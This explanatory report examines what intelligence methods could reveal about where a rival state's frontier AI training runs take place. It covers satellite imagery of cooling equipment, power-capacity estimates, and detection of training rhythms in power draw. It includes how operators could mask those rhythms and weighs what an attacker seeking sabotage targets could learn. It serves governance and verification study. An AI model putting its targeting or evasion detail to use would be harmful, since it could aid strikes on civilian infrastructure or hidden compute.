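# Locating and identifying a rival's frontier AI training runs: what intelligence could and could not show

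## What an attacker would have to know

A frontier training run is the weeks or months of computation in which a developer produces or substantially improves one of the most capable AI models of its day. Some strategists argue that a state might attack such a run on a rival's territory, or threaten to, if it believed the finished model would give the rival a lasting advantage. A run that another state sees this way can be called a "decisive run". An attacker would first have to find the run, which takes more than locating a large data center.

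### Models, chips and megawatts

Most of the models at issue are large language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model consists of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them using vast amounts of text and other data until the model performs well. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a recent frontier run takes around 10^26 arithmetic operations, and developers use hundreds of thousands of specialized chips to finish in a reasonable time. A cluster is a group of chips networked to work on one job. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do tasks. The same chips can usually do either training or inference. Because the weights are data, anyone who copies them has the model.

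Chips differ in performance, so researchers compare computing capacity in a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware from public sources, defines this unit as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site's size is more often given in megawatts of IT power, the maximum electricity its computing equipment can draw. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50 percent, by Epoch AI's estimate. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

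*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the rule of thumb that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives a somewhat higher figure per chip, about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle as the largest site Epoch tracked, at about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the second largest, at about 946. By late November the estimate for Colossus 2 had risen to 1,246 megawatts, or nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, making it the largest. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

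### Why anyone asks

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for deterrence by sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It lists possible measures ranging from espionage through covert sabotage and cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Every measure after espionage depends on "knowing what to target". If a group stole a dangerous model and ran it on its own chips, a government that wanted to stop the group would likewise have to find those chips.

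Most of the public research is about whether states could verify a treaty limiting AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight such proposals, several of which list satellites, power monitoring, informants and intercepted communications as ways to find hidden computing. An attacker would use many of the same tools.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* gives the standard American names for them:

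- Imagery intelligence comes from pictures, including those made by radar and other sensors.
- Geospatial intelligence combines imagery with other information about places.
- Measurement and signature intelligence comes from analyzing physical traces, of which a data center's heat would be one.
- Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Information from intrusion into computer networks fits best beside it.
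- Human intelligence comes from people. The word suggests spies, but overt collectors such as military attachés gather most of it.
- Open-source intelligence comes from whatever is publicly available, from newspapers to commercial databases.

Arms-control specialists also use the term "national technical means" to mean a state's own tools for observing another from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to whistleblowers, customs data and financial records, because a state can use all of these without the other side's permission.

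### Seven questions

Finding a decisive run breaks down into separate questions, and a good answer to one gives surprisingly little help with the next.

| Question | Where an answer would most likely come from |
|---|---|
| Does a large facility exist? | Imagery, permits, news reports |
| How much AI computing does it hold? | Imagery and power data, plus records of chip supply |
| Who uses it? | Contracts, company filings, staff |
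| Is it training models or serving users? | Fine-grained physical measurements, staff, network access |
| Is this the run that matters? | People or communications inside the developer |
| When will the run finish? | The same sources, kept current |
| Where are the copies of the result? | Access to the developer's networks, or to those who manage them |

Finding out that an AI data center exists is the easy part, at least when the site is large and its owner is not hiding it. Big AI data centers need bulky outdoor cooling equipment, and thousands of people may work on building one. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and other open sources to cover 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. It warns that its coverage is incomplete, especially for sites below 100 megawatts.

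Size is harder to estimate. About 80 percent of the time, Epoch AI's estimate of a site's IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site put at 500 megawatts could easily be one of 360 or 700. Converting megawatts into computing capacity adds a second error because it depends on which chips are inside, so the computing estimate can be far off even when a satellite picture of the building is accurate. On November 6, 2026, for example, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, by almost half, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, according to *AI data centers updates*, its running list of corrections. The site's estimated power barely moved, from 199 megawatts to 197. The cut came from replacing the assumption of a single Huawei chip model with a mix of several Huawei models and a large number of Nvidia H20s.

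An attacker would also have to know who is using a data center. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says that "we often don't know for sure who's using the compute" once a site is finished, and the group's database marks some owners and users as "speculative". Ownership is a poor guide to the user, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies instead, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

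Colossus 1 shows how quickly information about a training site can go out of date. Elon Musk's company xAI used it to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced an agreement for all of the site's capacity, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips, and said the chips would improve service for paying subscribers. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, would carry on at its newer site, Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). A site known for training a frontier model had gone to a rival, apparently largely for inference, and the building need not have looked any different from above. Outsiders know about the change because the companies announced it, which a government project would have no reason to do.

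The fourth question is what task the site is running, which changed when the tenant did. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. One site can also run many jobs in parallel, and telling them apart is difficult even for inspectors with far more data than an outside observer would have. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a treaty under which inspectors attach power meters and network taps to the chips themselves. They conclude that working out what the chips are doing from such readings still involves problems without complete solutions.

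Even an attacker who established that a site was training models would not know that it was training the developer's next flagship, because most research computing goes to other work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research computing budgets that went to the final runs of released models. It was 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Combining OpenAI's 2024 figure with the even split of 2025 gives a crude estimate that final runs took about a twentieth of its computing. The years differ, and Denain and Wu measured money rather than operations. The share should also be higher at the largest clusters, where a developer would put its largest runs, but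 even those have room for much other work. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

The fifth question poses a deeper difficulty. A run is decisive because of what the resulting model will be able to do and what rivals believe it will be able to do, and neither has a physical signature. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which perhaps 10,000 copies of an AI researcher work around the clock to design their successors. Much of that work would be inference, so an attacker who had learned to look only for large training runs might miss it.

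An attack that comes after the training run has finished may destroy the chips but not the model. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and argued that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. These figures give a plausible range for a run's length, but to work out when it will end, an attacker would also have to know when it began, how long the engineers plan for it to last and whether it is on schedule. Even the end point is ambiguous, since developers refine a model in further rounds of training after the main one.

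Finally, an attacker would have to know where the copies of the model's weights are. Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so the weights of one model can be stored in buildings belonging to several companies. A stolen copy could be anywhere with enough chips to run it.

The order of difficulty isn't strict. A well-placed engineer might tell a foreign intelligence service when a run would finish without knowing which building it was in. But for an outside observer, each row down the table depends less on things that are large, fixed and visible, and more on facts that a few people know and can change.

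### The inspector and the attacker

Research on treaty verification is a poor guide to what an attacker could find out, because an inspector starts with far more information. Under the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, most existing capacity comes under control because its owners declare it. Inspectors need to detect only the sites that remain hidden, which they then bring under monitoring or dismantle. The host state has already answered the first three questions for most facilities before the search begins.

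An inspector can also act on uncertain evidence, because a satellite image only has to justify a visit. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses satellite images to plan its inspections. Baker and colleagues observe that a verifier can presume a violation if the host refuses, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make non-cooperation itself a violation. Inspectors can also interview staff. Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about an undeclared site, who include not only AI researchers but also construction crews, chip and energy suppliers, maintenance workers and finance departments. An attacker can approach the same people only in secret and has no right to an answer.

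So a false positive is much more serious for an attacker than for an inspector. An inspector who mistakes a harmless site for a forbidden one wastes a trip and causes some diplomatic irritation, while an attacker could destroy a data center that was answering customers' questions and provoke retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, partly so that they "need not rely on espionage alone" and partly to lower the risk of hitting ordinary consumer services. They are in effect conceding that espionage alone may not be good enough.

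An attacker's task is in some respects easier than an inspector's. An inspector has to show that no forbidden capacity is left anywhere, while an attacker needs to find only one project. The attacker also does not have to persuade third parties, a difficulty that Baker and colleagues count as a weakness of national intelligence when a treaty depends on it. If the attacker could not tell which site was the right one, it could disable every large site it knew of. That would be a far larger act of war, and it would still miss any site the attacker had not found.

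The deadline matters more to an attacker than to inspectors. Wasil and colleagues say verification should give "early and reliable warning signs", early enough that no state gains a meaningful advantage before the others notice. Inspectors who get an ambiguous warning can look again, but an attacker facing a run that may finish next month must act on the evidence it has or lose the chance.

Much of the verification toolkit also depends on cooperation that an attacker would not get. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites need no one's permission, but that aircraft need airspace access and power monitoring needs the utility's help. A hostile service would have to steal the utility's records or do without them. How often agencies manage such thefts is not public, and Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from outside what agencies could achieve by combining all their methods.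 Open research therefore sets a minimum for what a capable state can see, and that minimum is much better established for buildings than for the work inside them.

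## Satellite images of construction and cooling equipment

Open researchers usually first learn of an AI data center from something in writing, and rarely find one by scanning satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts as the usual leads. The *New York Times*, for example, first alerted the group to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. Satellite images become useful once the researchers know roughly where to look.

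In the Mississippi case, the researchers knew only the county. They searched it in Google Earth, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and zoomed in on buildings there that could have been data centers. The buildings matched an Amazon site the group had already identified in Indiana, which confirmed the identification. When a visual search like this fails, the researchers go back to text, because a permit application often gives a precise address. They also find some sites by chance, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park.

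*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) describes a search in the same order. "Hyperscale" is the industry's term for the very large sites that cloud companies run. The researchers took addresses from vendors' records, converted them to map positions and matched those to building outlines. They used high-resolution images last, to check that each point fell on a building that could reasonably be a data center. An address could still belong to a lesser building on the campus, and a new site might not yet appear in the available images.

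A secret project would leave fewer written leads, so an attacker would need leads from other sources, such as informants or intercepted messages, before satellite images were much help.

### Recognizing the building

From above, the main hall of a data center is a big box with a flat, pale roof, and so is a warehouse. Epoch AI tells them apart by three features in combination:

- Cooling equipment on the roof or the ground around the building, usually rectangular units with fans on top.
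- Backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in a row alongside the building.
- A substation, which connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is typically an open gray slab with boxes and cables on it, while in China a building often covers it.

The combination matters because each feature is common elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that a substation next to a data hall may serve an unrelated neighbor, and that power plants supplying a site may be far away. Its author is a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two sources aren't fully independent. Designs also vary, and Meta's Prometheus combines weatherproof tents, rented space and the company's traditional buildings, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

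These features can identify a building as a data center, but they don't show that it is used for AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe cooling as perhaps the main way to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, but they think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. To determine that a data center is used for AI, Epoch AI relies largely on the leads that brought it to the site.

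The detail an analyst can see depends on the image's resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at 10 meters, which is enough to see land being cleared, new buildings going up and roofs being added. The Federation's analyst puts the minimum for recognizing generators, substations and similar features at about 50 centimeters. Epoch AI prefers 30 centimeters or finer for cooling equipment because it needs to count the fans on each unit. One of the large fans at a Google site in Omaha is 5.5 meters across, so it would fill about half the width of a Sentinel-2 pixel but span about 18 pixels in a 30-centimeter image.

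Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent high-resolution picture of one site can cost several thousand dollars. These prices are a real obstacle for volunteers but not for governments. Clouds are a problem for both, at least with the ordinary optical images that open researchers mostly use.

### From fans to megawatts

Once researchers have located a site, they try to work out how much power it can use. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media that the group focuses on cooling because it often has little other information about power, and because it can estimate computing capacity and cost from power. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, so a site's cooling capacity indicates how much electricity its designers expected the computers to draw.

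Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models to them. For air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils filled with refrigerant, the model predicts capacity from the number of fans. Cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water, have a separate model. Depending on the equipment, the inputs include fan diameter and the floor space that each unit takes up. The results go into two formulas:

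IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which means a site needs somewhat more cooling than its computers alone would require. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally the energy a whole facility uses over some period divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean that no energy went to cooling or other overheads. Epoch AI's "peak PUE" is the same ratio for maximum capacity instead of average use. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. Switching between these two values alone changes the estimate of facility power by about a sixth.

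Epoch AI's worked example is a building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. A close-up image shows seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion is three gallons per minute to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts. The permit figure therefore converts to 48,160 tons, or about 211.7 megawatts, so the model's estimate was less than 1 percent too low.

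That impressive match is only for the capacity of the towers. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each of the site's three finished buildings at only about 79 megawatts of IT power. If the cooling overhead is between 1 and the default peak PUE of 1.2, the first formula would turn 210.5 megawatts of cooling into at least 175 megawatts of IT power, more than twice the listed figure. An analyst who counted the fans correctly but had only the formula to go on would have greatly overestimated the IT power. Google may have installed far more cooling than the computers need, as a reserve or for hot days.

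To convert power to computing capacity, Epoch AI divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. Epoch AI rarely knows which chips are inside, and satellite images don't help identify them. It infers them from its estimates of which chips the owner had bought by then, allowing about three months between sale and installation.

### How large the errors are

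About one in five of Epoch AI's IT power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. According to product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, and a still image doesn't show how fast the fans are turning.

In practice the model has done better. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. These tests are weaker than they look, because the model should do well on data used to tune it. Epoch AI says in a note that it tuned the model using the reference data and that the largest errors were originally bigger. A better test would use new sites whose true capacity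 became known only after the estimates were made, preferably in countries that use equipment from other manufacturers.

The worst published error came from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers, and its model gave a figure of 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers caught the mistake because this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and they later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The same mistake at another site might have produced a plausible number, and then only a second source would have exposed it.

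For this reason Epoch AI uses as many sources as it can find. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of each building's total power, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Permits for backup generators are often a good check because companies tend to size the generators for the site's full load. Epoch AI warns that this check is becoming less reliable at the largest AI sites, where backup capacity is increasingly well below peak load.

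An estimate that may be off by a factor of 1.4 is probably good enough for an attacker to tell a giant site from a medium one, but it isn't good enough to rank several giant sites of similar size. Epoch AI's best estimates combine permits, company statements and images of the same building, and a hostile state could not count on having permits or company statements for a secret project.

### Checking announcements against pictures

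The Federation of American Scientists study instead used images to check companies' claims about publicly known sites. Its first case was a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced it in October 2024 as a 100-megawatt facility with 20 halls and said it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement showed the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, which supported the claim that work had begun.

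On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but satellite images suggest they were not. An image from April 3 showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations. Much could have changed in the next 18 days, but crews still seemed to be working on the foundations in late May and June, and the steel was only nearing completion around late August. The analyst allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company's schedule was also slipping. It had first promised an operational site by the third quarter of 2025, but its April update gave December 2026 for the initial phase. Anyone following the images could have seen that the site would miss the first date.

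The second case concerned how many gas turbines xAI had installed to generate its own electricity at Colossus 1 in Memphis. According to the study, permits were available to xAI for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19 showed 12. The spring photographs were taken from an aircraft hired for the purpose, which would not be an option over a rival's territory. The analyst argues that a satellite could also have counted the turbines in the spring, which is plausible given the October count.

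Memphis also shows how much an analyst can gain from a single reliable number. The images alone showed only that two large substations were roughly the same size, but the local utility had published the capacity of one, 150 megawatts. The analyst inferred that the other would supply about as much, and this estimate matched the utility's plans.

Satellite images also show where construction differs from permits, which describe what a company plans to build. For instance, images showed that work on the second phase of Fairwater in Wisconsin had paused in January 2025.

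Predicting when a site will be ready is harder than recording its progress. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to pass one gigawatt of total facility power in May 2026. A year later, it estimated the site's IT power at 676 megawatts. Adding Epoch AI's usual 20 to 50 percent for overheads gives a total of 811 to 1,014 megawatts, so the site had barely reached one gigawatt, if at all. The forecast for Colossus 2 was much closer. Epoch AI predicted 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and later estimated nearly 1.5 million. However, both the forecasts and the later estimates are Epoch AI's own, so comparing them does not test the forecasts against the owners' real figures.

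Analysts usually have to infer even the date when a finished building starts operating. Epoch AI judged the first Omaha building operational in April 2024 because the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five. It dates the start of operations at the second building to November 2024, but recorded that it became confident of this only in April 2025. Images occasionally provide more direct evidence. In *CoreWeave Chester VA*, Epoch AI concluded that a building was operating because colored motion artifacts on the cooling tower fans indicated that they were turning. Turning fans show that something inside is producing heat, but not what the computers are working on.

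### What the skeptics got right

In late 2024, a year before Epoch AI launched its database, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, their view was that it is difficult to tell from images how many chips a site has, which type they are and how much power they consume. The study accepts that no optical image can show chips inside a building, but argues that images can still verify construction independently of the owner and support rough estimates of capacity.

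Epoch AI's estimates of data centers' power capacity from satellite images are rough, but far better than nothing. They are a less reliable guide to how much power a site is using at a given moment.

Heim and Pilz were right about chips. Epoch AI gives all three finished buildings in Omaha the same IT power, but it credits the first with about 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second with 48,000 and the third with 111,000, mainly because Google had newer chips by the time the third one opened. These figures depend on when each building opened and on estimates of which chips Google owned. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 Nvidia chips were running at Colossus 2 partly because the turbines and batteries looked finished and partly because Elon Musk had posted about them.

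Epoch AI counts buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center if they stand within about 10 kilometers of each other, whether or not a network connects them. A large total for a site therefore does not show that the site contains a single large cluster.

The study suggests a partial workaround for roofs, which hide the equipment inside from satellites. While a hall is still open, images of its foundations may show where the rows of equipment will go, and an analyst might use them to estimate how many racks the finished hall will hold. The method is unproven, and it works only if someone was already photographing the right site before the roof went on.

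### Searching without a lead

The Federation's analyst concludes that optical imagery is better for tracking construction than for discovering unknown data centers or monitoring activity at finished ones. Construction changes a large area of land over many months, and those changes are easy to trace in archived images. After completion, little changes except the cars in the parking lot, which show only that staff are probably there. Many data centers may also look too generic to recognize without a prior clue. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, which could have been the start of almost any construction project.

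Software might search satellite images more thoroughly than a person. The study calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present", but at least one program for recognizing data centers exists, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. They base much of their estimate of the detection floor on this result, which they acknowledge is a single analysis.

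This evidence is thin. A program that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. All the misses were at or below 3.2 megawatts, so the sample evidently had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the program could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten give the success rate above 10 megawatts without saying how many sites it is based on. If there were only ten, a program that misses one large site in ten would still find them all about a third of the time.

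A success rate on known data centers also does not measure false positives, which would matter most in a search of a whole country. A program that wrongly flagged one in a hundred buildings would produce around 1,000 false alarms in a search of 100,000 large buildings. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, though they thought this count was probably too low. Somebody would have to check every alarm by hand or with another source, and an attacker could not safely skip that step.

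A well-funded agency might manage a systematic search of a whole country, but the published work has not demonstrated one.

### How much the method has covered

Epoch AI's coverage is the best available measure of what open methods can do. Its database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By mid-September 2026, it covered 86 sites with 44 percent of the world's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate was 46 percent on December 3, 2026.

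The 90 percent interval around that last figure runs from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI calculates the share from its estimates of all the AI computing that manufacturers have sold, and much of that total is uncertain. The rise from 44 to 46 percent may therefore not be real, but the rise from 15 percent is much too large to dismiss.

The other half or so is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that began operating before 2024 and gives priority to large ones. Each added site has therefore tended to contribute less. The first 13 contributed more than one percentage point each, on average, and the next 73 about 0.4 each, though the world total was growing in the meantime. An attacker looking for a frontier run would care most about the biggest sites, which open researchers also tend to find first. But most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where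 leads are plentiful. The group has also studied sites abroad, including Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, but permits and company disclosures are often harder to find there.

Even in the United States, the cooling method does not work for some large buildings. Amazon's standard cloud data center has no obvious fans outside, and its cooling system is hard to analyze from directly overhead, so Epoch AI leaves it out of its cooling model. Such a building can still hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as companies pack more power into each building. For now, researchers can use the buildings' uniform look to identify them as Amazon's, as they did in Mississippi, but can infer very little from it about how much computing is inside.

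## Power draw and heat as signs of what a facility is doing

An observer can estimate how much power a site could use by counting its cooling units. To learn what the site is doing, the observer would have to measure the power it actually draws, or the heat it gives off, and recognize a pattern. Training has a distinctive pattern, at least when measured close to the chips.

### Why training has a rhythm

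In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then pause to exchange results so that they all start the next step with the same updated weights. No chip can move on until the slowest has finished. Power use is therefore high while the chips compute and drops on all of them at once when they pause. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a power supply that would absorb these swings, puts this near-instant drop at about 80 percent for an H100. If 50,000 H100s drawing 700 watts each paused together, the load would fall by about 28 megawatts.

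Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia measured the effect in racks of H100s during a large training job (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, 2025). The fluctuations were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or cycles of a third of a second to five seconds. Power dips for longer when the chips save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state that lets the run resume after a failure. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), power falls steeply at a checkpoint and shoots back up tens of seconds later.

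Ordinary cloud computing has no such rhythm because thousands of unrelated jobs start and stop at different times. Inference is similar. Each request begins with a short burst of heavy computing as the model reads the prompt, followed by a longer, lower-power stage as it writes the answer, but requests arrive at different moments, so the bursts mostly average out. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centers in which training left only about 3 percent headroom below the maximum power rating, while inference left about 21 percent.

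Demand for inference should also follow its users' day and fall at night. This daily cycle would be much easier to observe than a one-second rhythm, but the public evidence for it is weak. Choukse and colleagues give no inference data, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe data centers in general as flat loads with little daily variation. A service with users on several continents would have a shallower cycle, and its operator could run other work when demand is low. A strong daily cycle would therefore suggest inference, but almost any workload could produce a flat load.

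### From the chip to the facility's meter

Researchers have had the most success when measuring right next to a chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Software trained on these recordings could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in those recordings. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which does not happen during inference.

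The chip's own sensors also work well for detecting training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that the chip reports about once a second, such as power, memory use and utilization. Gargiulo and Kulp report that this method averaged 98.2 percent accuracy across twenty families of disguised training, but only 42.6 percent on the hardest case. The operator's software handles these readings and could forge them, so Gargiulo and Kulp prefer an external probe.

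These accuracy figures are a poor guide to what someone could learn from outside the building. The probe on the H200 was insensitive to signals below about 34 hertz, so it barely picked up the rhythm of a large run. It relied on much faster changes in one chip's activity, which a facility's power equipment would smooth out and thousands of other chips would drown out. A chip working alone also never waits for others, so it lacks the deep drops in activity that make a large run visible from farther away.

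Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied what a meter on a whole facility's power supply could reveal. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. In the simulation, either a large training run or inference took up 90 percent of the computing load, and smaller training jobs made up the rest. The rhythm of a real run's power draw changes over time because one overheating chip can slow all the others, so they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a tone as its pitch drifts.

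Their method detected at least 96 percent of the runs in five-minute recordings when the operator did not try to hide them. It also raised a false alarm in 1 percent of the recordings without a large run. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a site with no large run would trigger about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore also developed a test that combines a whole day's recordings and has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per day.

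Of eight simulated ways an operator might disguise the rhythm, only one, extreme variation in the work done per step, hid a large share of the recordings. Its strongest version hid the run in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the day-long test still caught 87 percent of such runs. In a small real training experiment, this disguise required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

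These results are more encouraging for treaty inspectors than for an attacker. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to about a third, and with one every two seconds the method did no better than chance. According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities typically compare planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. Each interval spans hundreds of training steps, and averaging over it hides their rhythm, so an attacker could not find it in stolen copies of ordinary utility records. The attacker would need to install a fast meter on the site's supply or get access to one already there.

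The simulation may also overstate how well the method works. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published measurements, but devised the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real traces. They searched for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, whereas Choukse and colleagues say the dips can be tens of seconds apart, depending on the size of the job. Inspectors could search for longer cycles too, and could calibrate the alarm on recordings known to contain no training, which an attacker probably would not have.

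Large swings in power draw travel beyond the site. Choukse and colleagues report that several utilities have documented effects on the grid from synchronized computing. They compare the risk to an incident in January 2019, when a malfunctioning power plant in Florida caused grid oscillations that stopped only when the plant was taken offline. The source was about 200 megawatts, and they expect that large training jobs could produce bigger swings. A frontier run whose power draw isn't smoothed would therefore plausibly leave some trace on the grid. But they are concerned with damage to equipment, and do not test whether someone elsewhere on the grid could link the swings to a particular building.

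### What blurs the rhythm

The risk of damage gives companies a strong reason to remove the very signal an attacker would look for. Choukse and colleagues tested three remedies:

- Software can give the chips dummy calculations whenever their power use drops. This slowed the real work by less than 5 percent.
- Newer Nvidia chips can keep their own power use above a set floor. In a simulation based on the measured training job, a floor of 90 percent of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5 percent.
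- Batteries or other storage in the racks can charge during the pauses and discharge while the chips compute, which wastes much less energy.

Companies already use software to smooth the power pulses from AI training. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that such software "completely mitigated" the pulses on a large training cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software the company has deployed on real training jobs.

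A power graph that looks flat may still contain a faint rhythm. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, raising the power level during the pauses did not hide any run from their detection method. Battery storage is a more serious obstacle, because a large enough battery could erase the rhythm from the outside supply. An inspector could move the meter to the chips' side of the battery, but an outside observer could not.

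Dummy calculations also make power draw a less reliable signal, since a site that runs them to keep its load steady appears to be doing more useful work than it is. Even without them, Kimpson and colleagues say, total energy use puts only a weak limit on how much hidden computing an uncooperative operator could be doing.

In simulation, the method could still find the main training run at a site shared with other customers, even when that run made up only 20 percent of the load. But analysts cannot tell from the rhythm whose run it is or how large it is. Smaller training jobs have rhythms too, as does fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a little extra training. The signal would also look much the same if the site changed hands.

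Some inference could look like training. Kimpson and colleagues point out that bulk jobs, such as testing a model on a large set of questions, can repeat the same steps on many chips at once. Servers that only process prompts can do the same under heavy demand. Non-AI programs with a regular cycle could also cause false alarms. The researchers' method detects a repeating schedule, but an analyst would need other evidence to conclude that a training run produced it.

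Reinforcement learning can lead to the opposite mistake, in which an attacker takes an irregular load as proof of ordinary service to users and misses an important run. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing. Some attempts take far longer than others, and developers can have one group of chips generate attempts while another updates the weights. The load may then have no regular rhythm, or one much slower than the simulated method searches for.

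### Heat and turning fans

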